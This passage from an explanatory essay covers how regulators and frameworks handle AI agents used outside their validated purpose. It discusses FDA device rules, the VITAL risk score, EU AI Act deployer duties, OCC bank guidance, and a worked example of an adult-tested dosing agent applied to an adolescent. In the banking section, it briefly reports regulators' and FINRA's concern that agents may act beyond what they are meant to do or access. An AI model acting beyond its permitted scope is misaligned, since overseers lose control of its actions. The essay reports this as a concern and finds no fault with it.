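There are also good arguments for general models. A small hospital may see too few cases of a rare complication to train a model, and a model trained on its records may learn the hospital's mistakes, such as a habit of missing pneumonia in patients who can't describe their symptoms. A group of 50 hospitals, each with its own local version, would have to test and monitor all of them. The models that Hasheminasab and colleagues trained on Pakistani notes did badly on American ones, so a hospital can't assume that a neighbour's local version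 will suit it. The context switching that Li and colleagues propose would make local versions unnecessary if it worked.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a hospital can buy a general model and still test it locally. Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that repeated local validation should replace the usual one-off external validation. Local validation seems the better starting point. If the general model passes, the hospital avoids the cost and risk of retraining. If it fails, the hospital learns what needs to change and has some of the data for changing it.

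Adapting an agent often means changing its instructions, guidelines or tools, as Penda Health did when it adapted AI Consult to Kenyan guidelines. A hospital can make such a change in an afternoon without any training data. But each change creates an untested configuration, and staff may be tempted to skip the silent trial because the change is so easy to make.

### What the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require every hospital to go through this sequence. It reviews medical devices, including some software, according to their intended use, meaning the purpose the company offers them for. The FDA judges that purpose from evidence such as labels and advertising. A company that has tested software on adults can seek permission to sell it for adults, but would generally need a new review before selling it for children.

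Software changes more often than most devices, so American law allows a company to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, it might retrain a model every year on new scans and release the new version only if it detects at least as many fractures as the old one. The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, limits these plans to changes that keep the device within its intended use.

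A great deal of software for doctors never reaches this review. Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016 if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
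- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA last issued final guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under the previous version, from 2022, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still generally counts as a device, because the doctor has no time to check its reasoning.

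The fourth condition makes the doctor responsible for noticing when the software applies a finding to a setting where it doesn't hold. The doctor can miss this error if the citation is genuine. The FDA recommends that developers describe the studies behind the advice and the groups in which they haven't tested it, but it doesn't check whether developers of exempt software do so.

For drugs, the FDA uses a narrower idea called context of use, the specific role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. Its draft guidance of January 2025 gives the example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A company wants to use a model to decide which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital. This use is high-risk because the decision rests on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. The company would therefore need stronger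 evidence than if doctors also examined each participant. Using the same model for a different drug or decision would need separate justification.

The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, so a company could use an agent like Medea to choose a target without meeting these expectations. Later laboratory work and trials will test the drug itself, but they won't reveal better targets the agent passed over because it lost track of the cell type.

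### Validating agents in drug development

In *VITAL*, a framework published in November 2026, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues try to turn context of use into a validation procedure for agents. They work at the drug company AstraZeneca, the trial contractor IQVIA, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine. They examined 113 sources, compared existing regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 experts. Traditional software validation checks that a given input produces the expected output. An agent may take different steps each time it gets the same input, so they propose testing its searches, tool calls and hand-offs as well as its final answer.

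VITAL has four layers. A company first writes down who will use the agent, which data it may consult, which decisions it will influence and what it must never do. It then sets basic controls, such as limits on the agent's permissions. Next it tests the agent's behaviour, for example with repeated runs and missing data. Finally, it keeps enough documentation for an outsider to reconstruct what the agent did.

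The amount of testing depends on a risk score:

$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}$$

*A* runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves text, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The first two multipliers run from 1 to 1.5, and the one for patient impact runs from 1 to 3. An agent that weighs up competing trial designs has an *A* of 9 and a value of 1.5 for each of the three multipliers. Multiplying these gives 30.4, which is rated "very high".

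Burugupalli and colleagues applied the framework to four tasks and then repeated the scoring with smaller multipliers:

| Agent's task | Original score | Score with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse how common a disease is and how doctors treat it | 10.0 (high) | 8.8 (moderate) |
| Rank hospitals as trial sites | 6.9 (moderate) | 6.1 (moderate) |
| Suggest how to rescue slow recruitment | 11.7 (high) | 8.0 (moderate) |
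| Compare trial designs | 30.4 (very high) | 17.6 (high) |

Three of the four tasks fell into a lower category, which would reduce the evidence required. The researchers describe the multipliers as illustrative and advise each company to set its own, so a company could choose multipliers that let it do less testing.

Nobody has yet shown that VITAL works. The four applications show how to fill in the framework, but they don't test whether agents validated this way make fewer mistakes, or whether two assessors would give the same agent the same score. The researchers call for tests of reproducibility across assessors and organisations.

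The score also doesn't account for how far the new setting differs from the validated one. An agent that recommends treatment and has been tested only on adults would get the same score for use in children as for use in adults. Elsewhere, VITAL calls for revalidation when the intended use changes. It also lets a company reuse evidence from another test only if the system's configuration, data, permissions, workflow and pass marks are "sufficiently aligned" with the new use. This rule is sensible, but VITAL gives no measure of alignment, so two careful companies could reach opposite decisions.

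The low score for ranking trial sites is also debatable. Burugupalli and colleagues rate the task as having no plausible patient impact because humans make the final choice and the agent doesn't decide who is eligible. But the choice of hospitals influences who enrols. If the agent favours hospitals that recruit quickly and these have few patients over 75, the trial will provide little evidence about that age group, and every agent that later cites the trial will lack that evidence too. The framework does include a check of which populations the recommended sites represent, so a company that follows it fully might notice the problem.

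### When a European hospital becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act also relies on the developer's stated purpose, but gives more duties to the organisation using the system, which it calls the deployer. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, defines the intended purpose, including "the specific context and conditions of use", in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For a high-risk system, the provider must use data that reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system.

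Even when a high-risk system is an approved product, a deployer such as a hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

A deployer can also become a provider, with all the provider's duties, by changing what a system is for. This happens when the deployer gives a system that wasn't high-risk a high-risk purpose, as when a bank has a general office assistant assess people's creditworthiness. It also happens when the deployer substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk. Under the Act, changing the purpose for which a system was assessed is a substantial modification. The new provider must then manage the risks, prepare technical documents and put the system through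 a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, they begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital that starts using an old system for new patients without changing its design might argue that the exemption still applies. However, European medical device law is already in force, and someone who changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's duties under it.

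### American banks after SR 11-7

For 15 years, the main American guidance on financial models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators warned that even a sound model could be risky if a bank used it outside the environment it was designed for. A bank might do this deliberately, by applying a model to new products or markets, or without noticing, because market conditions or customers' behaviour had changed. The warning covers a lender that uses its cut-off abroad or keeps it through a recession.

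The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, still warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. It advises banks that do so to consider analysing the new use and its limitations, and to review whether their existing controls are adequate. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

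A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for these systems. This division of responsibility is awkward when an agent uses a traditional model. Suppose a bank has validated a credit score for American borrowers, and an agent uses it to assess an applicant whose entire credit history is from another country. The mistake is the agent's decision to use the score for this applicant, but the guidance covers the score and not the agent.

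The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the first of its 16 components is defined purpose and permitted use. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deployment and again after a material change, a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who can use it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it.

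The framework creates no new requirements, but the OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This is a reasonable way to allocate an examiner's time. But like VITAL's score, it ranks systems by how much harm they could do and gives less guidance on how to tell whether evidence from one group of borrowers applies to another.

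Banks can close some of that gap themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) advises them to write an agent's boundaries as testable rules, including when it must abstain or pass a case to a person. "Decline any applicant with less than two years of American credit history" is easier to test than "Use for consumer lending" because a program can check it before the agent sets a price.

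Regulators also ask banks more about what agents are allowed to do than about where their evidence holds. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that a central concern was whether AI systems exceed what they are meant to do or access. By October, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), American regulators were asking how banks limit, audit and shut down agents, and the Bank of England was pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An agent could stay within its permissions and still misprice a loan by applying another country's rules.

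FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond the scope their users intended. It adds that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge to carry out complex, industry-specific tasks consistently.

### An agent tested on adults and a 14-year-old patient

Suppose that a hospital has an agent that reads records and recommends drug doses to doctors. The developer tested it only on adults, and the hospital wants to use it for patients aged 14 to 17. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so the dose depends on how well the kidneys filter the blood. Doctors estimate this from creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. For adults, a common formula combines creatinine with age and sex. For children and adolescents, doctors often use the bedside Schwartz formula, which needs height:

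$$\text{filtration rate} = 0.413 \times \frac{\text{height in cm}}{\text{creatinine in mg/dL}}$$

For a 14-year-old boy who is 150 cm tall and has a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, the children's formula estimates kidney function at about 48 mL/min/1.73 m², low enough for doctors to reduce the dose of many drugs. The adult formula gives about 84, which would usually call for the full dose. An agent that used the adult formula could retrieve the correct dosing table, do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend too much of the drug.

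In the United States, the hospital's position depends on whether the agent counts as a device. If the FDA has cleared it for adults, the developer can't market it for adolescents without further review, and a plan for retraining it on adult records wouldn't change that. But the FDA doesn't generally regulate how doctors practise medicine, so they can use a device outside its cleared purpose. If the agent meets the four conditions for exempt decision support, the FDA won't have reviewed even the adult results. In both cases, the hospital largely has to decide what evidence is enough. If the agent shows its formula, the doctor could catch the mistake, but a surgeon who mostly treats adults may not recognise that the formula is wrong for an adolescent.

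In Europe, software that recommends doses would usually be a medical device that needs outside assessment, so it would count as a high-risk system once the duties for such systems begin in August 2028. The developer would have to state that the agent is for adults. The hospital would have to follow that instruction, either by not using the agent for 14-year-olds or by asking the developer to extend its purpose. If the hospital made adolescent dosing a routine use without the developer's agreement, it would probably become the provider. It's less clear what happens if one doctor does this once, since that could breach the instructions without changing the agent's purpose.

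Whatever the law requires, the hospital could run the same sequence of tests. It would start with old records of adolescents and have pediatricians judge the doses. The few adolescents with weak kidneys matter most, but one hospital might see only five or six a year. It would need to pool records with other hospitals or invent cases with a range of heights and creatinine levels. A silent trial would then show whether height is in the record when the agent needs it, since hospitals that treat mainly adults may not measure it at every visit. Until the agent passes, a simple rule can block its use for anyone under 18.

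All of these rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because it may have no stated intended use to exceed. If a company sells an assistant for office work and tells customers not to rely on it for medical advice, the FDA has little reason to treat it as a device, even though a doctor can still ask it for the boy's dose. The European rules cover more here, since a hospital that gives such an assistant a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. But someone has to notice that the purpose has changed, and a hospital may not know what its staff type into a general assistant.

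Approval for adolescents wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because regulators approve a system for a population, while an agent chooses its evidence for each patient. An agent that had passed every test on adolescents could still find a new trial of adults and apply its findings to the boy. None of these rules requires a check, when the agent gives advice, that the people in the trial were like the patient.
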